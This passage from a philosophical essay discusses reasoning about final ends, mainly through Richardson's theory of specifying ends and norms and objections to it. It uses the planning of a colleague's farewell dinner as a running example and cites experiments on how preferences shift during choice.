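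Cammack is right that no definition is needed, but Wiggins was not looking for one. Everyone in Maria's office knows what "a good farewell" means, but they could still disagree about which of the three options would be one. If Cammack replies that they should choose whichever option they find most appealing, she gives the same answer an instrumentalist would, although she wanted to distinguish Aristotle's view from Hume's.

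### An objection from Aquinas's reading

Readers who follow Thomas Aquinas, the medieval commentator on the *Ethics*, object to Wiggins's view that the virtues are constituents of happiness. They argue that if the virtues are parts of the ultimate end, they serve no higher end, so when two virtues conflict, a person has no common end by which to decide between them and can rely only on situational appreciation. On Aquinas's interpretation, perfect happiness is contemplation, and the other virtues bring happiness only in a secondary way. We love them for their own sake but also for the sake of something further, so we can in principle resolve conflicts between them by looking to the highest end.

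Both sides can cite passages from Aristotle. In the last book of the *Ethics*, he ranks contemplation above everything else. But as Hirji (2018) points out in *Acting virtuously as an end in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle sometimes describes virtuous actions as ends, and he has to if he wants them to be constituents of happiness. He seems to want this at least until chapter 7 of the last book.

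Wiggins can reply that his reading does give the virtues a common end, which is the whole life they belong to. People want a part for the sake of the whole as well as for itself. When kindness and honesty conflict, a person can ask which action would be better as part of a good life. This is less definite than asking which would lead to more contemplation, but it is more likely to help. A woman wondering whether to tell a friend that his novel is bad will learn very little by asking which answer would leave her more time to contemplate. Defenders of Aquinas's interpretation also concede most of what Wiggins's theory of deliberation requires, namely that the highest end is not a universal rule and that wise people still have to appreciate their situation.

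### If Wiggins is wrong about Aristotle

Cammack says that people who debate what an interesting holiday is are doing philosophy, not practical reasoning. This is true of people who have no holiday planned. But the couple who wanted to go to Norway have to book something by Friday, and they will pay a deposit once they decide. They are reasoning about what to do in order to make a choice, so they are deliberating in the modern sense, even if Cammack is right that Aristotle did not think we deliberate about what our ends consist in.

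They do not even have to think of the holiday they choose as a means. In an example that Sylvan takes from Richardson, a diner wants something light and vegetarian, sees that only one salad fits, and thinks it would be very nice. She wants the salad for its own sake, not as a means to eating something light and vegetarian, though she came to want it by reasoning from that more general intention. Sylvan thinks the term "constitutive means" hides the difference between this kind of reasoning and using a tool. Wiggins needed constituents to count as "toward the end" only because he was interpreting Aristotle. When he speaks for himself, he can simply say that people reason from vague ends to more definite ones.

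If Aristotle is right that human beings have a natural end, a specification of the good life can get that end right or wrong. Someone who adopts Wiggins's account of deliberation without this belief needs another explanation of why one specification is better than another. In *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson asks how people can avoid specifying an end arbitrarily when their other ends bear on the question and may conflict. He begins his answer by reconstructing Aristotle's account of practical wisdom.

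Kolnai's difficulty also remains, although specifying an end can sometimes remove a conflict. The woman who cannot afford both to visit her friend and to save money might decide that being a good friend to him means ringing every Sunday, which she can do while still saving. But if he lives alone and has just come out of hospital, she may only have described her choice to save money in a way that makes her seem a good friend.

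## Richardson and Millgram on reasoning by specification

The woman with the train fare may only have been excusing a choice she had already made. But some ends are so indefinite that nobody can start pursuing them without first specifying them, so there is no earlier choice to excuse. Millgram (2008) gives an example in *Specificationism*.

### "Build what?"

In the 1970s and 1980s, several French government bodies and their main contractor, Matra Transport, spent around half a billion francs on an automated transport system called Aramis. A passenger would board at a station, enter his destination and read his newspaper until he arrived, without changing cars or stopping at any station on the way. Millgram imagines describing this to someone who spends much of his day in rush-hour traffic. That person might well say that it was a great idea and that they should build it, and Millgram thinks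 the right answer would be "build what?"

A supplier couldn't quote a price for even a door from that description. The supplier would need to know how wide to make the door, which depends on how many people a car holds and whether they bring prams. Someone has to decide these things, and the decisions affect what sort of journey people get. Suppose 98 passengers an hour arrive at one station, spread evenly over 49 destinations, so that two an hour are going to each. If the designers choose ten-seat cars and wait for each to fill, the first passenger will wait about four and a half hours for the tenth. If they give everyone a separate car, a car has to leave every 37 seconds. If they let people with different destinations share, the cars will have to stop on the way, which Aramis was meant to avoid.

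Millgram describes the thinking that goes into designing a project like Aramis as specifying "an initial, very thin description of a goal". An instrumentalist could say instead that the designers were looking for the best means to a definite end, such as moving the most people for the least money. But a bus might do that better, and the people who liked the idea of Aramis wanted the journey with the newspaper. Testing a motor would not show whether a ten-minute wait or a single stop would spoil that journey. The designers could buy studies and prototypes before they had finished specifying the goal, and probably needed some to learn what was possible, but they could not order the system itself until they had decided what it was.

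### Richardson's three conditions

Richardson took the idea of specification from Wiggins, defined it formally in a 1990 paper, "Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems", and developed it in his 1994 book, *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*. The definition applies both to ends and to norms, such as the principle that doctors should respect their patients' choices. Medical ethicists soon took it up because their principles were often too general to decide a case and sometimes conflicted. Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, sets out three conditions for specification, which we can call narrowing, substance and relevance.

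Narrowing requires that whatever satisfies the absolute counterpart of the new end also satisfies the absolute counterpart of the original. The absolute counterpart of an end or norm is what you get by reading it as holding without exception. Richardson needs this phrase because he thinks people seldom hold their ends and norms in so strict a form. A woman who believes in keeping promises would not usually blame a man for missing lunch to take his neighbour to hospital. But to check whether one norm narrows another, it helps to set such exceptions aside. If *S(p)* is the set of all the ways to satisfy the new end, read strictly, and *S(q)* is the same for the original, then narrowing requires that

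S(p) ⊆ S(q)

which means that everything in the first set is also in the second.

The manager asked for a good farewell for Maria for at most £600. Suppose the colleague specifies this as a good farewell in the form of a dinner for twelve on Friday, for at most £600. Anything that satisfies the new end also satisfies the old one, so the new end passes. A dinner for fourteen at £45 a head would cost £630, so it fails. The colleague might have a good reason to ask for another £30, but that would be asking to change the end.

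The new end has to include the word "good", because some dinners for twelve are miserable. If the colleague aimed at just any dinner for twelve, she could achieve her new end without achieving the manager's. But "a good dinner for twelve" is still somewhat vague, and she may have to specify it further by deciding whether to have speeches.

Substance requires the new end to add real content. In the 1990 paper, Richardson listed the kinds of clause that do this. They settle what the action or end is, or where, when, why, how, by what means, by whom or to whom it is to be done. "A dinner for twelve on Friday" settles what the farewell is, when it will be and how many will come. "A good farewell, with or without speeches" satisfies narrowing but settles nothing, since every farewell either has speeches or lacks them. Richardson also excludes clauses that merely turn "all" into "some" or write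 in an exception. "A good farewell, unless the office is busy on Friday" would give the colleague an excuse not to hold the farewell, but it wouldn't help her plan it.

Relevance requires the added clauses to bear on the original end. Suppose the colleague aims at a good farewell dinner for twelve and £20 worth of new batteries for the smoke alarms. Together these would cost £560, so anyone who achieved this end would also have given Maria a good farewell within the budget. The clause about batteries also has plenty of content but, unlike the guest list, it has nothing to do with saying goodbye to Maria.

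### How specifying differs from deducing and from finding a means

If the company had a rule that everyone who leaves after twenty years gets a dinner for twelve, the colleague could deduce that Maria should get one. The colleague can't deduce this from the end of giving her a good farewell, because a gathering could be a good farewell too. The entailment goes the other way: if Maria has had a good farewell dinner, she has had a good farewell. A person who specifies an end therefore adds something that doesn't follow from it, and she can add the wrong thing even if she has all her facts right. Richardson accepts this, and in his chapter on specifying ends he calls the hope of reconstructing practical reasoning as deduction "a chimerical distraction".

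He also thinks people benefit from not treating their norms as absolute. Suppose a patient refuses a treatment that would help him. A doctor with two absolute rules, to respect her patients' choices and to do what benefits them, has to break one. If she treats them as general rules, she can specify both. Furlan suggests adding clauses about whether the patient is competent to decide, and about how large and how certain the benefit is. The doctor might conclude that she should respect the choices of competent patients and press treatment on others only when the benefit is large. If this patient is competent, the two rules no longer conflict.

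Narrowing also distinguishes specifications from causal means. Booking a table is a causal means to the farewell dinner. If the restaurant floods on Thursday, the colleague has still booked the table, but Maria has had no farewell. But the colleague cannot give Maria a good farewell dinner without giving her a good farewell. This holds even if the specification mentions a means, as Richardson's list allows. "A good farewell dinner in an upstairs room hired from the pub" includes a way of getting the room, but anyone who achieves it has also achieved the farewell.

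### Fit as the standard

The gathering and the book of letters meet the three conditions as easily as the dinner does. The conditions determine whether one end specifies another, not how well. In *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson holds that a person should specify an end in the way that achieves the best fit among all her ends. She becomes aware of the ends that matter partly through a trained perception of her situation, an idea he finds in Aristotle's account of practical wisdom.

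Suppose the colleague plans to invite "the people who know Maria best" and takes this to mean Maria's own team. Then she remembers that Maria has had tea with the caretaker every morning for years. She is surer that the caretaker should be invited than she is of any general account of who should be. She therefore revises her general aim to fit her judgment about him, by changing her account of who knows Maria best.

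Richardson defends this way of reasoning against the nineteenth-century English philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick held that when two practical considerations conflict, people can resolve the conflict rationally only by appeal to a third that is more general and better supported than either. In his encyclopedia article *Moral Reasoning*, Richardson explains how this leads to the demand for a single ultimate principle, such as the principle of utility, that conflicts with nothing and so needs no further principle above it. He replies that a more general consideration is not always more authoritative. Garver, in *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review with the same title as Richardson's book, quotes Richardson's remark that in moral and practical matters "the most concrete propositions are among the firmest", and the judgment about the caretaker is an example.

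This also gives Richardson an answer to Kolnai, who could not see how people weigh two ends without a common measure. In *Moral Reasoning*, Richardson calls two options deliberatively commensurable if, before choosing between them, a person can adequately represent everything relevant to the choice along one dimension of value. Mill thought nobody could choose rationally without such commensurability, and Kant thought the same about choices that concern only one's own interests. Richardson thinks people can also deliberate by adjusting their ends to fit one another. John Rawls defended a similar method in moral theory.

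The colleague, for example, wants a farewell that suits Maria, who goes quiet in a crowd, but she also wants to leave nobody out. She could work out which of these matters more, or she could ask what leaving nobody out would involve. It might mean that everyone eats together, or that everyone gets a chance to say goodbye. If she settles on the second, she can put on tea and cake for sixty on Friday afternoon at £1 a head and hold the dinner for twelve that evening, for a total of £60 + £540 = £600. She has then specified one end so that it fits the other, without assigning a weight to either.

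She might only be making excuses, like the woman with the train fare. One way to find out is to imagine being one of the forty-eight who are not going on to dinner, and ask whether a slice of cake would feel like having said goodbye. If she would feel left out, the specification does not fit her own judgment about how to treat people. Richardson's standard therefore gives her a test, though she has to apply it honestly.

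### Ultimate ends

In *Ends in deliberation*, Richardson (1994) discusses three obstacles to his view. One is the regress argument that readers find in Aristotle, which assumes that people can judge an end only by a further one. That would put ultimate ends beyond deliberation. Another is the suspicion that deliberation is not about ends at all. The third is the worry that ends are many and conflict, so it is unclear which should give way.

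Richardson answers the regress argument by rejecting its premise that reasoning about an end requires a further end above it. People can reason about any end, even an ultimate one, by fitting it to their other ends and judgments. Someone who wants above all to live well may be more certain that a life without friends would be a poor one than she is of any definition of living well. She can use that judgment to specify her ultimate end. In *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson argues that Aristotle does something like this in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he establishes what happiness is by working through people's opinions about it.

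Garver compares this with a remark by Charles Taylor, also about Aristotle. A good life includes some contemplation, some part in politics and a well-run household, but Taylor denies that contemplation is good because it belongs to such a life. He thinks it truer to say that the life is good partly because it includes contemplation. On Garver's reading, Richardson similarly thinks that an ultimate end organises a person's other ends and gives them meaning but does not justify them.

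Richardson thinks such an end can still be called ultimate because it regulates other ends, or overrides them when they conflict. In *Moral Reasoning* he adds that the end for which a person acts partly indicates what she will not do. A woman who practises medicine as part of living well will turn down a post that leaves her no time for her children, even if she would cure more people there. Her end of living well regulates how she pursues medicine, although practising medicine taught her much of what she knows about living well.

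Richardson thinks his method also works for ultimate ends unlike Aristotle's. Kant held that morality obliges people to adopt two ends, their own perfection and the happiness of others. Both need a good deal of specifying, since nobody can perfect every talent or make everyone happy. Richardson sketches a Kantian theory in which people specify ultimate ends by fit, and he takes the success of both the Aristotelian and Kantian versions as evidence that his method does not depend on either philosopher's wider views.

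One of Garver's examples does not match the formal definition of specification. A student starts out wanting to be a doctor, but the more he learns about medicine, the better law school looks. Becoming a lawyer is not a way of becoming a doctor, so the student has replaced his original end rather than specified it. Richardson can call this deliberation about ends, because the student may have specified a more general end, such as having a satisfying profession, and found that law fits it better. But if the student had no such general end, Richardson needs an account of how people replace ends as well as how they narrow them. He can appeal to fit again, though the three conditions no longer apply.

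If no end is beyond question, when should a person stop deliberating? Richardson replies that practical argument has no particular stopping place, and that "it is the sovereign deliberator who declares closure". Garver remarks that people may not always welcome this. Someone who has accepted an end for good reasons may have to give it up when better ones appear, and some people would rather hold it without reasons and keep it safe. Garver also thinks that philosophers who denied that people can reason about ends often had practical motives. On his account, Mill and Sidgwick wanted to protect people from having to defend their way of life in public. Garver's remarks suggest that people could have good reasons not to deliberate about certain ends even if they can, though this is not an argument against Richardson's theory.

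### When two specifications fit equally well

Furlan objects that specificationists have given no satisfactory method for comparing rival specifications. He also suspects that they have to decide which principle matters more before they start, since otherwise they would not know which one to narrow. The doctor whose patient refused treatment narrowed her duty to benefit patients so that it gave way to a competent patient's choices. She could instead have narrowed her duty to respect choices so that it gave way whenever the benefit was large. If she relied on a hunch about which duty was weightier, she was balancing principles intuitively, which Richardson had criticised for its "arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding".

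The difficulty is easier to see in a mathematical model of coherence from Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt's "Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction" (1998), which Millgram lists among his references. The model divides a set of elements, such as beliefs or aims, into those a person accepts and those she rejects. She satisfies a constraint between two elements that support each other by accepting both or rejecting both, and a constraint between two that conflict by accepting one and rejecting the other. The most coherent division satisfies the most constraints, or the greatest total weight of constraints if some count for more.

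Suppose the colleague is considering four elements: the dinner, the gathering, Maria's comfort, and having everyone eat together. The dinner supports Maria's comfort, and the gathering supports having everyone eat together. The dinner conflicts with the gathering, because there isn't enough money for both. It also conflicts with having everyone eat together, and the gathering conflicts with Maria's comfort. The colleague can satisfy all five of these constraints either by accepting only the dinner and Maria's comfort or by accepting only the gathering and having everyone eat together. She can break the tie by giving more weight to one of the two aims, but Richardson hoped to do without weights.

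Richardson is not committed to this model. He can reply that a tie is a reason to go on specifying. The colleague resolved hers by asking what leaving nobody out would involve, which led her to think of the tea and cake, which was not among her four elements. He can also say that fit rules out many options even when it leaves two. The £600 printer, for example, fits nothing she is trying to do. If two good farewells still remain, she may pick either, much as Schmidtz's runner picks the run or the bicycle, and nobody would say she had reasoned badly. In the medical case, he can ask the doctor why she narrowed the duty she did. She might answer that a competent adult has to live with the treatment and that she does not. Other people can examine that reason, but they could not examine a hunch that one duty was heavier.

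These replies work well for farewells and fairly well for doctors, but they are less satisfying when someone has to choose between two ways of life. A woman who might either take over her father's farm or stay with her orchestra could find that either choice fits everything she cares about, if she specifies her other ends to suit it. If she farms, she will come to think of music as something to play with neighbours on winter evenings, and if she stays, she will think of looking after her father as something to do by telephone. Richardson would say that she is the sovereign deliberator and has to declare closure, while an instrumentalist would say that she just picks. It is hard to tell how these descriptions differ, unless there was already something in her for the right specification to match.

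In later work on moral norms, Richardson accepts that there may be nothing to match until people settle the question. According to Cruft's *Moral powers and the moral community* (2023), Richardson thinks that morality contains gaps and conflicts, which people can fill by creating new norms in three steps. First, two people work out together how to respect a right that one has against the other. Two neighbours might agree, for example, that the right to a quiet night means no drumming after nine. Then other people accept the arrangement, and eventually the moral community ratifies it. Nine o'clock may have fitted no better than half past nine, but once everyone accepts it, a drummer who carries on until half past is in the wrong. This gives people a good reason to follow a specification that was partly arbitrary when they made it. The woman with the farm has no neighbour to agree with, so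 this account does not help her much.

### Fitting together badly chosen ends

A person can also make her ends more coherent by caring about fewer things. In the model, if the colleague accepts the dinner and keeps both of her aims, she satisfies only three of the five constraints, but if she stops wanting everyone to eat together, she satisfies all five. Her aims are then more coherent, but she is a slightly worse colleague. Similarly, a man who cares only about his stamp collection, and who specifies friendship as having people to swap stamps with, may have more coherent ends than most people.

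Richardson does not want people to achieve coherence in this way. He also requires a person's ends to fit their considered judgments about particular cases, some of which are firm. If the stamp collector would be ashamed to skip a friend's funeral for an auction, he already has a judgment that conflicts with his idea of friendship. But if he would not be ashamed, coherence gives him no reason to change. Aristotle would have said that the man's upbringing had spoiled his perception. Richardson borrows the idea of trained perception from Aristotle but claims that his method does not depend on Aristotle's view of the good life, so it is harder for him to say that this man's training was bad.

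*Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) makes a related argument against the medical ethicists who adopted specification. To make a principle such as "benefit the patient" more specific, a doctor has to appeal to what is good and bad for human beings, and so needs a theory of the good. She may not need a whole theory, but she does need to know that losing one's sight is bad, and she does not learn this by finding that it fits her other principles. Garver makes a similar complaint about Richardson's book. Richardson shows that people can deliberate about final ends but does not say what those ends are, and Garver thinks this neutral approach fits poorly with conclusions so close to Aristotle's.

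The best defence of Richardson is to limit what he claims. Coherence can be the standard for reasoning well about ends without guaranteeing that the ends are good, just as a juror can reason well from the evidence and still convict an innocent man. The stamp collector then reasons well despite living badly. This answers the sceptic who said that nobody can deliberate rationally about ends, but it doesn't show that such deliberation would lead people to good ones.

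Millgram thinks people can also discover that an end is not worth having by trying it. He argues in an interview, *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, that adults learn what matters from experience, by being disappointed or pleasantly surprised and then generalising. They can save themselves trouble by first testing part of what they want. The couple who planned a week's walking in Norway could spend a wet Saturday in the hills near home before they pay the deposit. If they are miserable, they have learned something they would not have learned by comparing the holiday with their other ends.

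Richardson can accept this and say that the couple's misery gives them a new judgment for their ends to fit. But then coherence alone does not account for their improved idea of a holiday, which also depends on the walk. Millgram's point is stronger for people entering an unfamiliar way of life. He argues that people keep creating new specialised occupations and moving between them, and that nobody arrives in a new one already knowing what is worth pursuing there. A newcomer has few relevant judgments for a new end to fit. Millgram himself took up philosophy expecting to solve problems that would stay solved. He found that they did not, and that taking other people's solutions apart was rewarding in itself.

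### Too many combinations to check

Nobody could check how every possible specification fits with all of her ends. In Thagard and Verbeurgt's model, there are 2ⁿ ways to divide *n* elements into accepted and rejected. The colleague's four elements allow only 16 divisions, few enough to check one by one. Thirty elements allow more than a billion, and an adult cares about more than 30 things. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that finding the most coherent division belongs to a class of problems with no known method that is both exact and fast in every case. Millgram raised this difficulty against coherence theories in "Coherence: The Price of the Ticket" (2000).

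If she settles for a division that scores close to the best, it may still be nothing like the best one. If the colleague gives slightly more weight to Maria's comfort than to having everyone eat together, the division that accepts the dinner scores highest. The one that accepts the gathering comes a close second, but the two differ on all four elements. If she knew only that her plan was nearly as coherent as possible, she could not tell whether it would produce the right farewell or the opposite one.

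Richardson does not need anyone to search through every combination. Furlan quotes his claim that once people have specified their norms adequately for a given context, "it will be sufficiently obvious what ought to be done". The colleague can compare the dinner with the gathering, notice that the caretaker is missing, and put him on the list. Scientists reason about theories in the same way, without ever checking all their beliefs against one another. But Richardson then has to give up the standard of best fit among all of a person's ends. He can ask only that a specification fit better, as far as she can tell, than the alternatives she has thought of. If she has not thought of the tea and cake, she may reason properly and still choose a farewell that hurts forty-eight people.

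### Twelve people who know her best

Maria's former husband, who works in accounts, was married to her for fifteen years, so he is clearly one of the people who know her best. If the colleague planned a dinner for those people and invited him, she would satisfy the wording of her specification but ruin the evening. She could add "except former husbands", but somebody else may have quarrelled with Maria last month. Furlan cites two philosophers who doubt that such additions could ever be complete. H. L. A. Hart thought that rules in ordinary language always have an "open texture", so people need judgment to apply them. John McDowell held that however carefully someone wrote down her moral outlook as a set of rules, cases would arise in which applying them mechanically would strike her as wrong.

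Richardson can answer this objection because he wants only to make an end definite enough for the situation at hand, not to write a complete code. He does not treat the result as absolute, so the colleague can specify the end again when she sees the name on the list. Her narrowed end also had to keep the word "good", and a dinner that makes Maria miserable is not a good farewell, whatever else is true of the guests. The invitation betrays the original end, but the dinner then fails to satisfy the narrowed end too. The colleague will catch the mistake only if she keeps the original end in mind and does not rely on her more convenient version of it.

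Furlan reports that the theologian and ethicist Albert Jonsen, in his own account of specification, requires the qualifying clauses to "respect the intent of the original norm", as well as bring it closer to particular cases. Richardson's narrowing condition, by contrast, concerns only what satisfies the norm. The difference matters most when the original norm contains no word like "good". If the manager had asked just for "a dinner to mark Maria's retirement", a dinner with her former husband would have satisfied the request, and only someone who knew what the manager intended could say what was wrong with it.

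Furlan also thinks that Richardson contradicts himself. Richardson says that whatever satisfies the specified norm satisfies the original, which suggests that the original's content stays the same. But he also says that specifying a norm modifies its content, which is how it helps people with conflicts. Both can be true, at least for ends. Every good farewell dinner is a good farewell, so the colleague who organises one has done what the manager asked. But a gathering without a dinner no longer counts as success for her, and she now has a reason to ring the restaurant. She has kept the original end and added to what it requires.

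Narrowing is more difficult with norms. If a doctor narrows "respect patients' choices" to "respect the choices of competent patients", whatever she does to follow the new rule is something the old one required. But she can follow the new rule perfectly and still override a confused patient's choice, which the old rule, read strictly, forbade. So narrowing ensures that each act of following the new norm also follows the old one, but not that someone who follows the new norm does everything the old one demanded. Richardson can say that the doctor never held the old rule strictly, but she would still have to explain to the confused patient's family why it never protected him.

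Some specifications meet all three conditions and still seem like a betrayal. Suppose the colleague wants a promotion, and invites the twelve most senior people who have worked with Maria. They are all fond of Maria, the dinner costs £540, and Maria enjoys it. The guest list is relevant to the farewell, and the farewell is a good one. The choice even fits the colleague's own ends better than any other, since she can thank Maria and impress the directors on the same evening. The choice is wrong because she used the manager's request to serve a purpose of her own, and left out people who were closer to Maria to do it.

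Richardson could say that this does not fit the colleague's other ends if she also wants to be honest with the manager. If she does not, his standard does not rule it out, because it requires only that an end fit the rest of a person's own ends. That is reasonable for someone planning her own life, but the colleague is specifying an end for somebody else. The ends it should fit are mostly the manager's, and she would have to ask about many of them.

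## Are ends found or decided, and must one stay fixed?

Suppose the colleague does ask, telling the manager that the budget won't cover both the dinner and the gathering. The manager thinks for a minute and says "the dinner". Perhaps the manager had wanted a dinner all along and needed the minute to notice. Or perhaps the manager had no preference until then and formed one by thinking about it. An instrumentalist who accepts the second description has to add that the manager just picked, but Richardson would deny that the manager just picked.

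An instrumentalist can say that the politician who came to care about the homeless and the walker who stopped at the ditch each kept some further end and found a better way to serve it. If the instrumentalist is right about every such case, nobody ever reasons about a final end.

### A further end for every change

This redescription is often correct. If a man gives up Spanish for Portuguese when his firm moves him from Madrid to Lisbon, he probably wanted to talk to his neighbours, and he would say so if anyone asked. He changed his plans because he moved, and we need not suppose that he reasoned about a final end.

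But people can also redescribe cases in this way when there is nothing to find. Suppose a woman chooses hill-walking over chess one Saturday in May, and chess over hill-walking one Saturday in June, though she has learned nothing new in between. She seems to have changed what she wants. An instrumentalist can avoid this conclusion by putting dates on the outcomes:

U(walking in May) = 1, U(chess in May) = 0

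U(walking in June) = 0, U(chess in June) = 1

A woman with this utility function has wanted the same thing throughout, namely to walk in May and play chess in June, and she chose correctly both times. Anyone could write a function like this for any series of choices, even if the woman had made them by tossing a coin. We could not use it to predict what she will do in July. An instrumentalist who says that the woman always wanted "to do whatever seemed best at the time" has likewise given her an end that fits any series of choices and doesn't help us predict the next one.

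Fehige writes that if a case causes problems for his definition of desire, we can exclude the case, and that "the details can be rigged" until the concept fills its role in a theory of rationality. Refining a definition is legitimate. But if he allows no case to count against the claim that people who change their ends are serving desires they already had, the claim reflects how he uses the word "desire" rather than a discovery about those people.

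A person has discovered a further end only if there is evidence of it besides the change it explains. The further end of the man in Lisbon explains why he used to chat with his neighbours in Madrid and skipped the classes on Cervantes, and why he took up Portuguese and not Greek. By contrast, "living well" does not explain why a woman stayed with her orchestra instead of taking over her father's farm, because it would have explained taking over the farm equally well.

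Suppose two people want the same things, as far as anyone can tell, and have the same information. If they come to care about different things because of something neither regards as a reason, such as which option they read about first, then their earlier desires probably did not settle what they would come to care about. That would count against the redescription. An instrumentalist could insist that their desires differed from the start, but if her only evidence is that they came to care about different things, she is again inferring the earlier desires from the outcome. She could still say that both of them just picked.

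She must also be careful not to accept too vague a further end. If she says that the manager wanted a good farewell all along, she is right, but the dinner serves that end by being a good farewell, so he still had to specify what a good farewell would be. Unless his idea of a good farewell already favoured the dinner, she has described his view in her own terms.

### Two job offers

Psychologists can ask people what they care about before and after they face a choice, though they cannot make the same person deliberate twice from the same starting point. Slovic's *The construction of preference* describes the view that people often construct their preferences while being asked about them. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, looked for this effect in 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles.

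The students imagined that they were about to graduate and were looking for work in marketing. They rated possible job features, such as a cubicle or a private office, from −5 to +5. They also said how much weight they would give the commute, office, salary and holidays, from 0 to 8. After an unrelated task, they read two job offers. One company, Splendor, offered a private office and an 18-minute commute, but paid $600 less than the industry average of $40,000 and gave little holiday. The other, Bonnie's Best, paid $800 more than the average and gave more holiday, but the job came with a cubicle and a 40-minute commute. The psychologists put one job in a fun part of town and the other in a dull industrial district, and swapped the locations for half of the students.

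When Splendor was in the fun part of town, 92% of the students chose it, compared with 28% when it was in the dull part. The students then rated everything again, and their ratings had shifted to support their choices. Those who had chosen Splendor now gave more weight to the office and the commute than those who had chosen Bonnie's Best, although the two groups had not reliably differed on either before they saw the offers. Only the weights for salary did not shift in this way. Nearby restaurants seem to have swayed the students' choices and, through those choices, their views about cubicles, even though restaurants are not much of a reason to mind a cubicle less.

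This result seems to count against the redescription, unless the students chose first and then justified themselves. In a second experiment, with 80 more students, the psychologists removed the difference in location and told the students to wait before deciding, because a corporation might buy one of the two companies. The students gave new ratings before anyone asked which way they were leaning. The psychologists multiplied each feature's rating by its weight and combined the results into a score, with negative numbers favouring Bonnie's Best. Among students who went on to choose Bonnie's Best, the average score moved from −0.11 to −0.23 while they were waiting, and to −0.27 after they decided. Among those who chose Splendor, it went from 0.07 to 0.08 and then to 0.11, and the first change was too small to be reliable. Of the four weights, only the one for the commute shifted reliably.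 So there is fair evidence that some people's evaluations shift before they commit themselves, but less evidence that their weights do, and Dewey's man was trying to set his weights when he compared the two suits.

The two groups in the second experiment had also differed before they saw the offers. Most students seem to have chosen the job they already slightly preferred, and then come to prefer it more strongly. An instrumentalist can say that the students found a preference and exaggerated it.

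### What happens to the new preferences

If the students had discovered what they wanted, we would expect their preferences to last. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, repeated the experiment with 28 students and asked them again a week later. On a scale from −5 to +5, the ratings favoured the job a student chose by an average of 0.41 beforehand, 0.95 at the time of the decision and 0.10 a week later. With 82 other students and two pairs of jobs, the shift had disappeared within about 15 minutes in three of the four groups. Simon and Spiller (2016), in *The Elasticity of Preferences*, had people make the same choice again after six to eight weeks. The participants' preferences had almost returned to their starting point, then shifted again to support the second choice, whichever option they chose.

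The weights did not recover as fully. In the study with 28 students, the average weight they gave to the drawbacks of the job they chose fell from 5.7 to 4.6 when they decided, and was about 4.8 a week later. Simon and colleagues also note that they had changed the wording. At the time of the decision they asked about a cubicle "at Bonnie's Best", so the higher salary there may have made the cubicle seem better. They doubt that this could explain why all the features shifted in the predicted direction.

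*Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations* reports five experiments on choosing between snacks, which found similar shifts in how people rated a snack's pleasantness and nutritional value. These shifts were larger when the choice was harder, which is when people's earlier preferences help them least. But *Complicating Choice* reports that when a decision turns out to be easier than people expected, they do the opposite, exaggerating small disadvantages of the better option and rating the two options more alike. This effect too disappears once they have chosen. People seem to be adjusting their evaluations until the decision feels about as difficult as it should, which is hard to see as finding out what they want.

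Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that experiments which compare ratings before and after a choice can seem to show a change in preference where there is none. Suppose a man has always liked pears slightly more than plums, but his ratings vary from day to day, and today he gives both fruits 60. He will probably choose the pear and rate it higher next time, so it will look as if choosing the pear raised his opinion of pears. Chen and Risen found that ratings spread apart even when people gave both sets of ratings before they chose. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined the results of studies designed to avoid this problem and concluded that choices do change preferences.

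Alós-Ferrer and Granic, in *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021), found no effect of choosing on preferences in a large online experiment with gambles for money. They made one gamble in a pair so plainly better that choosing it showed nothing about a person's tastes, then checked whether having chosen it affected later choices. This is good evidence that choosing alone need not change what people prefer, but it doesn't show what happens when people have to think about a difficult choice.

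Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, tried to observe the change as it happened. They had 178 people rate 100 snacks, choose between them in 50 pairs, and rate them all again. Two of the three groups also rated both snacks on sliders before confirming each choice. By then the gap between the two snacks' ratings had already widened in favour of the chosen one, by an average of 4.0 points out of 100 in one group and 6.5 in the other. In the final ratings, only about 2 points of that increase remained in each group. Lee and Holyoak acknowledge that people may have chosen silently and then set the sliders to match. They prefer to say that people were refining their estimates of how much they liked each snack, and that the part of the change that lasted may be a real improvement. If so, people made a small discovery about what they liked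 and temporarily exaggerated it.

### Nine designers and a litter bin

The students chose between two fixed offers, whereas the colleague had to think of the dinner, the gathering and the book herself. In that respect her task is closer to the one Dorst and Cross (2001), in *Creativity in the design process*, gave nine industrial designers with five to twenty years' experience. Each had two and a half hours to design a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train while thinking aloud.

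After 26 minutes, one designer thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor. He asked whether this would be outside the assignment, then realised that the train's toilets were already something similar. When he learned that they emptied onto the tracks, he was shocked and decided to change that too. He began to design a container that would suck in litter and compress it, then asked to discuss his interpretation of the assignment with the railway company. Another designer noticed that the brief used the phrase litter "system", and took this to include getting the litter off the train. He later left that part as it was, and gave up the idea of building the bin into the seat for lack of time. Five design teachers marked all nine designs and gave these two designers the highest overall marks, 6.6 and 7.0 out of 10.

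Dorst and Cross conclude that designers develop a problem and its solution together, each changing the other, rather than settling the problem before solving it. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* reports that this also happened regularly in a design team, often at the leader's prompting.

An instrumentalist can explain much of what the two men did. The one who dropped the seat was saving time, which is ordinary reasoning about means. The one who took on the toilets presumably already disliked sewage on railway lines, and had just learned that it was there. But nobody had asked him to improve the toilets. He applied his own standard to the client's problem and for a while made it part of the goal, and he was right to want to check this with the client.

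One part of the assignment looks much more like something the designers found. Their information sheets mentioned in various places that newspapers made up 40% of the contents of the bins, that the cleaners complained about collecting them, and that the railway was thinking about recycling. All nine designers thought of collecting newspapers separately, and each believed the idea was original. All 21 students who had done the same assignment in an earlier study thought of it too. When 30 people independently arrive at the same idea, the facts have probably led them to it. But the designers disagreed about what to do next. Some added a newspaper holder to each bin, while another put a rack at the end of the compartment. So the facts settled only part of what a good litter system would be.

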